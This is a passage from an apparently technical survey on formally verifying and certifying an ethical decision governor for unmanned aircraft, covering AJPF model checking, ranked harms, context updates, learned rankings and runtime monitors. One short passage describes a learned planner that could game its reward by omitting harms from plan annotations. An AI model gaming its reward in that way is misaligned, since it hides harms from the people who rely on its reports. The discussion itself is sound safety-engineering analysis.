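| Correct, as in the 2013 text | Left | Right |
| All ranks reversed | Straight on | Straight on |
| Hardware and people swapped | Right | Right |
| People and crewed aircraft swapped | Left | Straight on |
| Own aircraft and hardware swapped | Left | Right |

A test with all three routes doesn't detect the swap between people and the crewed aircraft, but a test without the left turn does. Neither test detects the last fault, because the only plan that hits the hardware also damages the aircraft. To detect it, the builder needs another scenario, in which one plan damages only the aircraft and the other damages only the hardware.

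Five of the 24 strict orders of these concerns select the left turn when all three routes are available. One of the five ranks damaging the unmanned aircraft as worse than hitting a person. It still selects the left turn because both turns damage the aircraft, so the choice depends on whether hitting the person or the lights is ranked as worse. Three simple comparisons would determine the whole order: the unmanned aircraft against the hardware, the hardware against people, and people against the crewed aircraft. The more complicated scenarios are still needed because people can accept all three comparisons and still object to what the agent does when a plan combines several harms.

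Reviewers need to check ties separately, since a property that allows either of two tied plans will pass whichever one the agent takes. Software can list the combinations of violations that tie. In the Erratic Intruder scenario, the two rules of the air share a rank, so a plan that breaks one ties with a plan that breaks the other if their remaining violations are the same. With two other concerns on the list, there are four such pairs. Plans with identical annotations also tie, even if one endangers a single person and the other a crowd, so the reviewers need to see descriptions of the plans as well as their annotations. If they prefer one of two tied plans, the builder should divide a concern or change a rank until the plans no longer tie.

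## Keeping the guarantee when the context or the ranking changes

When a builder splits a concern or changes a rank to break a tie, the aircraft runs a slightly different program from the one AJPF checked. The same happens if an operator later adds a concern about noise, starts flying to a hospital, or installs a planner that offers parachute landings. Whether the old proof still holds depends on what the engineers allowed to vary during verification.

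### Which changes void the proof

In their 2013 check, Dennis and colleagues fixed the concerns, their ranks, and the planner's three annotated plans, and varied only the intruder's behaviour. Changing a rank can make the old properties wrong as well as unproved. If someone moved the turn-right rule from rank 2 to rank 5, above hitting an aircraft, the agent should try returning to base before turning left. The old property for hitting an aircraft would then fail, because the untried left turn does not carry that risk. The engineer would have to rewrite the properties and run AJPF again.

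If engineers check the selector for every possible annotation, the result still holds when the planner offers a new plan, provided that the plan's annotation uses only concerns already on the list. The result doesn't cover a change in the ranking, because the engineers held the ranking fixed during the check.

Engineers could also check every ranking. Five concerns have 541 possible rankings, counting ties, and two plans have 1,024 combinations of annotations, so there are about 554,000 cases to check. With eight concerns, there are about 36 billion. At that size, it would be better to prove a theorem that the selector works for any ranking in which every pair of concerns is comparable.

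| Change | Check of one scenario | Selector checked for all annotations under one ranking | Selector proved for any ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan, existing concerns | Void | Holds | Holds |
| Changed rank | Void | Void | Holds |
| New concern | Void | Void | Holds if the concern has a rank |
| New context | Void | Void, unless it keeps the same concerns and ranks | Holds if the context leaves no pair unranked |

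After any change to the ranks, concerns or contexts, the engineer must also recheck the scenario properties, because even the theorem would not show that the new ranking is acceptable.

The inputs need new checks too. If the operator adds a concern about noise but nobody updates the planner, every plan will appear silent. Nobody will have verified the ordinary plans against the new concern either. Parachute landings would need a reliable forecast of where the aircraft might come down.

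### How Juno represents ethics and context

Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues built a mechanism for changing contexts into Juno, the system behind the smart home that would not evacuate. Juno combines a BDI-style agent with HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), an existing system that can apply several ethical theories. HERA works from a model that lists the available actions, background facts, possible consequences, and rules of cause and effect. The 2021 study used two theories:

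- **Utilitarian:** an action is permissible if no other action has a higher total utility.
- **Kantian:** an action is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also one of its ends.

In the Kantian version, a person is an end if one of the action's goals benefits them. They are a means if the action reaches its goal through a consequence that affects them, for better or worse. The condition is:

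∀p (means(p) ⇒ end(p))

The researchers found that users struggled to list the goals of each action, so Juno derives them. The user gives Juno some general goals, and Juno counts each one as a goal of any action that causes it.

A context is a pair ⟨φ, f⟩. The guard φ is a logical formula, such as "it is night", and f is an update applied to the ethical model when φ is true. An update can replace a utility or an effect on a person, and can add goals or background facts.

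In one example, an energy-saving system decides every ten minutes whether to turn off a light. Having the light off has a utility of 1. Poor visibility has a utility of −10 during the day and evening, but 0 at night, when people are asleep. Turning off the light in the evening would score 1 − 10 = −9, so the system leaves it on. Turning it off scores 1 at night, and also during the day, when people can see without it, so the system turns it off at both times.

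Juno repeats the following cycle:

1. It reads its sensors, updates its beliefs and draws further conclusions from them.
2. It resets the ethical model to a default, then applies the update for every context whose guard is true.
3. HERA works out which actions are permissible. Juno selects one of them, or does nothing if there are none.
4. Juno carries out the action and deletes any beliefs that the action has made obsolete.

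The reset prevents one context from affecting the next. In the smart home, the daytime update adds the fact that people can see. Without the reset, this fact would stay in the model after dark, and the house would have no reason to turn on the lights.

### What AJPF proved about Juno

The smart home in the case study could turn on the lights, turn on a games console, or evacuate the house. Its contexts included day, night with people awake, fire, noisy children, and a parent who wanted to watch television or wrap presents. The utilitarian agent turned on the lights in the evening and evacuated the house in a fire. When the children were noisy, it turned on the console so that the parent could watch television or wrap presents in peace.

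The Kantian agent turned on the console for the presents but not for the parent's television. In both cases it would be using the children as a means to the parent's goal, but the children benefit only from the presents. The Kantian principle can only forbid actions, so on a quiet evening it would permit both evacuating the house and turning on the lights, without preferring either. The researchers therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions.

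They verified one property for both agents:

□(B fire ⇒ ◊D evacuate)

D means that the agent has attempted the action. The property is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. AJPF explored every combination of contexts and every sequence in which they could change, and the property held for both agents. The researchers report no running times or numbers of states.

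Because of this coverage, the result still holds when known contexts combine in a new way, such as when a fire starts while a parent is wrapping presents. Changing a utility can invalidate it. Suppose that being safe has a utility of 50, as in one of the researchers' examples, and a tired parent gives quiet children a utility of 60. If the children are noisy during a fire, the utilitarian agent might turn on the console instead of evacuating the house. AJPF would return this case as a counterexample, which the researchers suggest would help users understand and correct their changes. Changing the ethical theory can also invalidate the result, since the agent failed to evacuate the same house under the principle of double effect.

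A builder could give Ethan the same kind of guards and updates, with ranks in place of utilities. Resetting to a default ranking would stop ranks meant for the runway from applying in the air. But Juno's default of doing nothing would be dangerous in an aircraft, and HERA does not check whether that default is permissible.

### Re-checking a learned ranking

Users may also want a system to learn their values and adapt to them. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* suggests a hybrid system that learns an ordering of values but stores it symbolically. The system could then re-verify its ethics during operation by testing the ordering against standard scenarios, and flag any preference that appears contrary to standard ethics. The paper describes this idea only briefly and does not implement or test it.

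Testing a learned ranking on the four landing sites from the same paper would flag a ranking that put property above people, but miss one that put animals above people. If the test scenarios were not demanding enough, a learned ranking could change a lot without being flagged.

AJPF would be too slow to run the tests during an emergency. At the speed of the Erratic Intruder check, checking four properties for each of the three scenarios of Dennis and colleagues would take four to five minutes, while the aircraft in the earlier head-on illustration met after 49 seconds. A faster computer would help, but checking the robot governor with three tasks took days.

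If engineers on the ground have already proved that the selector works for any ranking, the aircraft can test a new ranking without a model checker. It runs the selector on each standard scenario and compares the choice with the expected answer. For 1,000 scenarios with five plans each, finding the best plans would take 4,000 pairwise comparisons. With eight ranks, that is at most 32,000 comparisons of small whole numbers, which even a modest onboard processor could finish in well under a second.

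### Faster checks of a simpler model

In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions* (2025), Ghosh and Smith reported much faster model checking for an unmanned aircraft that taxis past obstacles, such as buildings and support vehicles, and then takes off. They label actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. For instance, turning right after 100 feet is forbidden if an obstacle is there. An algorithm builds a model of the possible movements and replaces transitions that involve a forbidden action with loops that leave the aircraft where it is.

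They then put six queries to the model checker NuSMV, including whether the aircraft can eventually take off. With 40 obstacles, the six queries took about 0.47 seconds in total on a desktop computer, and the slowest took about 0.12 seconds. The times rose only slightly between 3 and 40 obstacles, so a fixed startup time probably accounted for much of each. An aircraft might be able to rebuild and check such a model whenever an obstacle appeared.

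However, the results prove less than Ethan's. Ghosh and Smith check properties of a prototype model, not of an agent program, and five of the six queries ask only whether some suitable path exists. An aircraft could have a safe path to take-off and still take another. The model also has no ranking, so it cannot find the least bad option when every action is forbidden. Instead, it leaves the aircraft where it is, which would not help if the brakes had failed. According to *Formal Raising*, a 2026 chapter by the same two researchers also considers changing contexts and several agents.

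### What to do while a check runs or after it fails

None of these studies explains what an aircraft should do while it re-checks its ethics. For a learned ranking, it is sensible to keep using the last approved ranking, even in an emergency, and to store the new one separately until it passes its tests. If a test fails, the aircraft should report the scenario, the expected choice and the actual choice to a person.

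The aircraft should not switch rankings while pursuing an emergency goal, even if the new ranking passes verification. In the Erratic Intruder scenario, it might turn left under a ranking in which rule-breaking is minor, then switch to one in which it is serious. The full sequence of manoeuvres might then follow neither ranking. The aircraft should switch on the ground, or at least when no emergency is in progress.

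A new context is harder to postpone. If the aircraft detects that it is approaching a hospital and has no approved ranking for hospitals, it should stay outside while it obtains and tests one. If it has to enter, or is already inside, it needs a default that engineers approved before the flight, such as the formal ranking with people at the top. Failing the test would be a reason to leave or land, if the aircraft could do so safely.

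In *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) describe how to update the rules of a running system. They express each requirement as a rule with exceptions. In their example, a firefighting drone sounds an alarm when it starts its camera. If a person is nearby, it flies home instead, but if the temperature is also above 35 degrees, the rule imposes no obligation. Engineers check the rules for conflicts and redundancy at design time, then upload them as an executable model that a separate subsystem uses to steer the drone. When somebody refines the model, the new version goes to the running subsystem.

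The paper describes a process and a prototype, but it gives no timings and reports no proof about the drone as a whole. Its example shows why a small revision needs a fresh check. The researchers say the last exception takes priority, so a temperature of 40 degrees should cancel the obligation even when nobody is nearby. In the printed program, the drone sounds the alarm in that case, because the program checks the temperature only if a person is nearby. A companion paper, *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems* (Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2026), adds delayed responses and temporary suspensions to the rules, which gives engineers more interactions to check.

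### Limiting what can change

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that some ethical preferences should be settled while the system is running, rather than all in advance by its designers. They use Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the non-negotiable limits set by law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics, the choices that remain within those limits. In their example of an environmental monitoring drone, aviation rules are hard constraints, but the balance between data quality, residents' privacy and disturbance to wildlife can vary with the place and season. Designers would specify how the drone acquires and revises these preferences, and the drone would negotiate between the people affected.

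Autili and colleagues present a research agenda and state that they propose no concrete solution. Their open questions include how to learn from feedback without letting people manipulate the system, and how to represent those who are affected but don't take part. They object to fixed priorities because people disagree about them and acceptable trade-offs change. This objection is good for a monitoring flight that lasts for hours, but weaker for an emergency, which leaves no time to negotiate.

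A builder could apply the distinction to Ethan by fixing the highest ranks and letting users rearrange the lower ones. If four grave harms had fixed ranks and users could reorder four lesser concerns beneath them, engineers could test all 75 possible orders, counting ties, before the flight. Under the plan order, the users' preferences would matter only when plans tied on all the grave harms.

In *Formal Raising*, Rolf Drechsler and Christina Plump propose building explicit values into the development of AI, and they demonstrate an editable ranking. Their C program stores ethical properties and their priorities in a table. Protection of life has priority 100, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program compares actions in almost the same way as Ethan's corrected plan order compares plans. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks a lie above an answer that endangers that person's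 life. It reports ties so that a human can decide or add another property.

Editing the table changes the policy but not the comparison code, so a general proof of that code would still hold. Drechsler and Plump demonstrate the program with examples but do not report such a proof, and they leave context-dependent priorities to future work.

The table also lets an editor mark a property as hard. The program checks hard rules before it compares priorities, and it rejects an action that breaks a hard rule whenever an alternative breaks none. Non-discrimination is marked hard, although its priority of 80 apparently ranks it below protection of life. If one action discriminated but saved a life, and the other endangered a life without discriminating, the program would choose the second. Changing a single true-or-false entry can therefore put a rule above human life without changing any priority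 number. If somebody marked the turn-right rule as hard in an aircraft, the program would risk a collision rather than turn left.

Drechsler and Plump treat permission to edit the table as a security matter. Only authenticated teachers should be able to change priorities, and untrusted input must never modify the specification. This conflicts with letting an aircraft adjust its own ranking, because the feedback it learns from may be untrusted. A builder could let the software propose a ranking from that feedback, but require the ranking to pass the standard scenarios and get an authorised person's approval before the aircraft uses it.

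## Using the proof as evidence for certification

A regulator has to approve an aircraft with a fallback governor before it can share airspace. For a new type of aircraft, the builder presents evidence that the design meets the regulations, and an authority such as the FAA or the CAA issues a type certificate if it is satisfied. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins et al., 2018) describes certification as a legal judgement rather than a scientific one. A certificate means that the law can treat a system as safe enough, not that the system is guaranteed to be safe. A proof about the agent's choices can contribute to that judgement, but it covers only part of what has to go right in an emergency.

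### What the proof covers

A good outcome depends on five links, in this order:

| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The agent's beliefs match the situation | The brakes and the brake sensor fail together | No |
| Planner | The list includes an adequate plan | The planner never tries a sharper turn | No |
| Annotations | Each plan's list of concerns is right | The planner overlooks a worker beside the runway | No |
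| Selector | The agent takes a plan that no untried plan beats under the policy | The agent makes an emergency landing too early | **Yes** |
| Controllers | The aircraft carries out the plan | The autopilot turns too slowly | No |

Even for the selector, the engineers must check the general property, because some faulty agents would satisfy the four published properties. The engineers also need separate evidence that the ranking is valid and the planner is complete.

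A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much the proof could add. If each of the five links worked independently in 99% of emergencies, all five would work in about 95.1%. A perfect selector would raise this to about 96.1%. Real failures are unlikely to be independent, since one faulty sensor can corrupt the beliefs, the plans and the annotations together.

The proof gives a regulator an exhaustive check of the agent's reasons, which flight tests alone cannot provide. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit, and the other believes that speeding is the best way to avoid an accident. A speed recorder would show the same thing for both, but the first car needs a better source of information, while the second may have behaved correctly.

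### One wrong annotation

In the Brake Failure scenario, the agent should turn left, because a right turn risks hitting a worker (rank 3). Now suppose the planner's map does not show the worker, so the planner leaves that concern out. The table gives the ranks in each annotation:

| Plan | Correct annotation | Annotation the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Turn right | 1, 3 | 1 |
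| Straight on | 4 | 4 |

The agent compares the lists, finds that the right turn has the fewest and least serious violations, and turns towards the worker. AJPF would report no error because, according to the agent's beliefs, no untried plan is more ethical.

Correcting another omission would not be enough to protect the worker. The runway has lights on both sides. If the planner added them to the right turn's annotation, each turn would have ranks 1 and 2, and the agent could take either.

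A false belief that the brakes were working would do harm even earlier, because the agent would never ask the planner for alternatives.

### Twenty-three properties

Webster and colleagues did some of the groundwork for certifying an agent like Ethan. They wrote a Gwendolen agent, the Executive, to fly a simulated unmanned aircraft. It had no ethical governor. It repeatedly polled seven subsystems, including the fuel gauge, the route planner and the air traffic control radio, and decided what the aircraft should do next.

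The researchers used AJPF to verify 23 properties of the Executive. Eight come from the rules of the air and fifteen from airmanship, the conduct expected of a competent pilot beyond the written rules. The airmanship requirements came from interviews with experts.

| Subject | Properties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping clear of aircraft and obstacles | 6 | After a 500-foot alert in flight, the agent eventually starts its avoidance manoeuvre |
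| Clearance and weather before departure | 2 | The agent believes it is taxiing only if it believes it has clearance |
| Attention to the subsystems | 7 | The agent never permanently stops polling the fuel gauge |
| Completing the mission | 2 | The agent eventually stops pursuing a finished mission |
| Fuel checks | 4 | The agent has a fuel reading before it starts its approach |
| Airspace closures | 2 | The agent eventually diverts after a closure notice |

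The rules are less varied than the total suggests, because three of those about avoiding aircraft share one formula, and the two closure properties express the same requirement, one more strictly than the other. The set also leaves out many of the rules of the air. In a master's thesis at Liverpool, Liu translated sixty of these rules into temporal logic, but did not use them to verify an aircraft's program.

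For many properties, Webster and colleagues state the assumptions they rely on. For example, the clearance property keeps the aircraft off the taxiway only if the planner never offers a route without clearance and the flight controls never turn a command to taxi into a take-off. An assessor could ask for evidence to support each assumption.

Webster and colleagues observe that the safest action is sometimes to break a rule deliberately, and that airmanship might require this. But none of their fifteen airmanship properties tests it. One property requires the agent to keep its goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete, so an aircraft that ran low on fuel, landed on a road and dropped its mission would violate it. They acknowledge that it may be better to let the agent give up. The check on Ethan begins to cover the deliberate rule-breaking that the fifteen properties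 leave untested.

### Combining model checking with flight simulation

Webster and colleagues ran the same agent in AJPF and in a detailed flight simulator and used each to correct mistakes the other had missed.

The simulator showed that the flight model unrealistically let the aircraft turn instantly. Even the corrected model overestimated the closest distance between the two aircraft by 109 feet, possibly because it left out the time an aircraft takes to roll into a turn. The simulated aircraft stayed well outside the 500-foot limit, so the error did not matter in that encounter, but it could in a closer one.

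AJPF exposed an error in the agent. The Executive received a fuel reading at three points in its mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them, so it could hold contradictory beliefs about the fuel level and approve a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly. The simulated flights never revealed this error because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel. AJPF found a counterexample in under six minutes, after searching 28 states. After the researchers added the missing deletion, AJPF searched all 365 states in just under two hours and found no violation.

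Adding physical detail to the environment model can reduce what a check covers. If the environment sends only an on/off alert about an intruder, AJPF can try both values and examine everything the agent might do next. If the environment gives the intruder a position and speed, AJPF explores only the encounters in that model, so the avoidance code goes unchecked if the intruder never comes close enough to trigger it. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest using several models with different levels of detail.

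A builder could do the same with Ethan. AJPF would check the selector against abstract alerts and annotations, and a flight simulator would test whether the selected manoeuvres, flown one after another, keep the aircraft apart. The simulation would first need a real planner in place of the stand-ins.

### Examining a program as regulators examine pilots

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer controls the vehicle, as an autopilot does. The rules layer follows the regulations in normal situations. The principles layer takes over in exceptional situations, when the system may have to break a rule. Ethan's ordinary plans belong to the rules layer, and its fallback belongs to the principles layer. The researchers describe the 2016 work on Ethan as an initial attempt to verify decisions of this kind.

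They work out what a certifier should check by starting from how authorities license people. Examiners test a pilot's flying skill and knowledge of the rules, and simulations and scenarios can test a program for the same abilities. But examiners also assume abilities they don't test, such as noticing that a wing has come off. A program may register only the resulting instability and choose manoeuvres that need two wings. A fallback governor is particularly vulnerable to such omissions because it exists for situations that the ordinary plans did not anticipate.

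As an example of an ethical decision, the researchers describe a drone that is about to crash. It can warn air traffic control and cross a virtual boundary around an unpopulated area, or obey the boundary and crash where people live. A human operator has to understand that crossing the boundary is better. The researchers would have engineers verify a program's priorities if it represents them explicitly, and otherwise test its behaviour in scenarios designed to present such choices. Ethan's ranking allows its priorities to be verified, but an assessor should ask for scenario tests as well.

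A certifier would also need to know when the system may override a rule, how it recognises such a situation, and how it decides what to do. The answers can differ between countries. According to Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, German law at the time did not let drivers exceed a speed limit even to save a life, on the argument that nobody should endanger one person to save another. A policy that ranked speeding as less serious than a fatal collision would therefore have conflicted with that law.

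The researchers also want regulators to specify how much work the system must do, because an automated air traffic controller could otherwise prevent every conflict by grounding all aircraft. Likewise, an unmanned aircraft that never took off would never break a rule against hitting people in flight.

### The regulators' positions

DO-178C is the main standard for showing that civil aircraft software is acceptable, and its supplement DO-333 explains how developers can use formal methods, including proof, to meet its objectives. However, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues found in 2020 that these documents said relatively little about autonomous operation, and that the autonomous systems in their case studies, which included unmanned aircraft, were unlikely to obtain certification at the time.

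One obstacle is that certification often assumes a finite, unchanging list of hazards that engineers can identify in advance, whereas a fallback governor is meant for hazards missing from that list. Another is that the model checker, AJPF, could contain an error that hides an error in the agent. Webster and colleagues say AJPF would have to pass a rigorous qualification process before the FAA or the CAA could accept its results.

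British guidance from 2010 required an unmanned aircraft to be as safe as a crewed one, to behave equivalently, and to be transparent to other airspace users. A builder could cite the requirement for equivalent behaviour to argue for a fallback governor, since human pilots can depart from a rule in an emergency. But the International Civil Aviation Organization's 2011 guidance favoured human control, calling a remote pilot essential for flights near other civil aircraft.

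The FAA's Part 108 proposal would leave more of the response to a sudden emergency to software, so evidence about that software would matter more.

Standards on ethics are less specific. The British standard BS 8611 (2016) helps designers identify and reduce the ethical harms a robot might cause. The IEEE, an engineering association, began work on standards for transparency and fail-safe design. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues caution that a recommendation such as "have a high level of transparency" is too vague to certify against.

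### Staying within the certified limits

A certificate describes the aircraft and its surroundings as they were during the assessment, but sensors wear out and conditions change. Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose that an autonomous system should check whether it is still within the limits under which it was certified. If it detects that it has left those limits, or is about to, it tries to keep the problem from getting worse. The researchers call this self-certification, although the system does not issue itself a new certificate.

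The agent would use four models. The safety model contains the limits and assumptions from the original safety assessment. The self model describes the system's components and how they should behave. The task model contains its goals, and the interaction model specifies what it must tell people.

In their example, an unmanned aircraft must send its status to the operator at least once a second:

□◊≤1 send(status, operator)

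Here ◊≤1 means "within one second". The self model defines the antenna as working if and only if it can both send and receive. When the antenna is damaged, the agent learns that the antenna no longer works. A monitor infers that the aircraft cannot send and warns the agent of a critical failure. The agent can then look for another way to communicate or, in the worst case, make an emergency landing.

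The monitor's conclusion doesn't follow, because an antenna that cannot both send and receive may still do one. The researchers later say that it might have lost only the ability to receive. If the agent trusted the warning without investigating, it could make a risky landing because of a faulty inference. Monitors need verification too, though they are usually simpler than the systems they watch.

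Fisher, Collins and colleagues want ethical decisions to be made by a rational agent whose reasons people can inspect and whose choices engineers can verify. They say such verification can prove that the agent will always take correct, "even safe and ethical", decisions. This claim is too strong if the agent's beliefs can be false. Their self model is useful here because it gives the agent evidence about when to distrust a sensor.

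### Monitoring the unproved links

Run-time verification compares what a system does with a formal specification while it is running. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* recommends it alongside checks on an agent's decisions, because those checks assume that the sensors are correct. A builder could monitor each of the unproved links:

| Link | What a monitor could check | What it could miss |
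|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Whether readings arrive on time and agree with other sensors | An error that affects all the sensors |
| Planner | Whether plans arrive in time and the aircraft can fly them | A better plan that the planner never proposed |
| Annotations | Whether a separate forecast finds the same harms | A person whom neither forecast includes |
| Controllers | Whether the aircraft follows the planned path | A failure too sudden to correct |

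Fisher, Collins and colleagues give the example of a sensor that should report twenty times a second. If the rate drops to ten, the agent can infer a fault and rely on other sensors. A sensor that has lost its calibration is harder to detect, because it can send wrong values at the expected rate.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues say that run-time verification does not suit properties whose violation would be unacceptable even if the system detected it. If a monitor detected the worker only after the aircraft had turned right, it would only record the accident. The annotation check therefore has to finish before the agent selects a plan.

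The builder must also decide what an alarm should do. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes a road vehicle whose designers used a model checker to show that it keeps a safe distance from other vehicles. If the surroundings stop matching the designers' model, the vehicle enters a safe-stop mode. An aircraft in flight or without brakes has no equivalent mode.

If an annotation is disputed, one option is to treat the plan as if it also violated the gravest concern. In the example of the missing worker, the right turn would then have ranks 1 and 4, and the agent would turn left. But if the monitor disputed every annotation, all the plans would look similarly grave, so engineers need to approve a default for that case before the flight.

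### Plans and annotations from a learned component

A neural network or language model could replace the hand-written planner without invalidating a general proof about the selector, as long as the replacement used only approved concerns. But engineers would need different evidence for the planner and the annotations, because they could not read the replacement's reasons the way they can read a BDI plan.

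*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* recommends connecting a learned component to the actuators through a governor that keeps its output within set limits, rather than directly. Ethan already separates the planner from the selector that chooses a plan. But the selector cannot limit the damage from a wrong annotation, because the annotations are its only information about harm.

The same article lists three weaknesses of machine learning, all of which could affect annotations. A component may fit its training data too closely and perform badly elsewhere, meet a case unlike anything in that data, or exploit a badly specified reward. For example, if training rewarded a planner whenever the agent selected its plan, the planner could learn to leave out concerns, because a plan with no listed violations always looks best.

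Even accidental annotation errors become more dangerous when the agent compares more plans. Suppose one plan would damage property and twenty others would each hit a person but do no other harm. The component that annotates the plans overlooks the person in 1% of cases, independently for each plan. The chance that at least one of the twenty looks harmless is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Whenever that happens, the agent selects a plan that hits someone. A longer list can contain a better plan, but it also makes the agent more likely to choose a plan because its annotation is wrong.

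A builder should therefore measure errors on the plans the agent selects, not just on an average plan. Having a separate program write the annotations, using the predicted flight path and the positions of people and obstacles, would also help. A language model could then suggest an unusual manoeuvre without judging its harm. If the model described the manoeuvre in ordinary language, the software would have to translate it into precise commands, and that translation would need testing too. The software should reject any plan without an annotation, because Ethan would otherwise treat it as harmless.

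If the component keeps learning after deployment, engineers should freeze it during flight and test each new version on the ground, as they would a learned ranking.

### What an assessor should ask for

The assessor should ask for the following documents, all for the same version of the aircraft and its software:

1. **The claim:** the exact property the engineers proved, including its qualifications about beliefs, available plans and the ethical policy.
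2. **The rules:** each rule the agent follows, with its legal text, its formal version, the assumptions behind the translation, and a list of the rules left out.
3. **Sensor tests:** rates of missed and false detections in the expected conditions, and the thresholds that turn readings into beliefs.
4. **Planner tests:** the manoeuvres the planner considers, its model of the aircraft, and its slowest response time.
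5. **Annotation tests:** how likely a harm must be before the planner lists it, and how often the planner overlooks harms in the plans the agent selects.
6. **Approval of the ranking:** who approved it, which scenarios they saw, and where they disagreed.
7. **The model-checking record:** the program, the properties, the environment model, the size of each search, any properties that held vacuously, and the errors the engineers found and repaired.
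8. **Tool qualification:** evidence that the model checker is reliable, and an account of any difference between the program it checked and the one that will fly.
9. **Simulation and flight tests:** results for whole sequences of manoeuvres, with any remaining differences between the models and the aircraft.
10. **Monitor specifications:** what each monitor checks, how engineers verified it, and what the aircraft does after an alarm.
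11. **The change procedure:** which changes to the software, the ranking or the operating area require new evidence, and who can authorise them.
12. **The legal basis:** the exception that permits the aircraft to depart from a rule, the person in command, and a sample of the log from which that person would report the departure.
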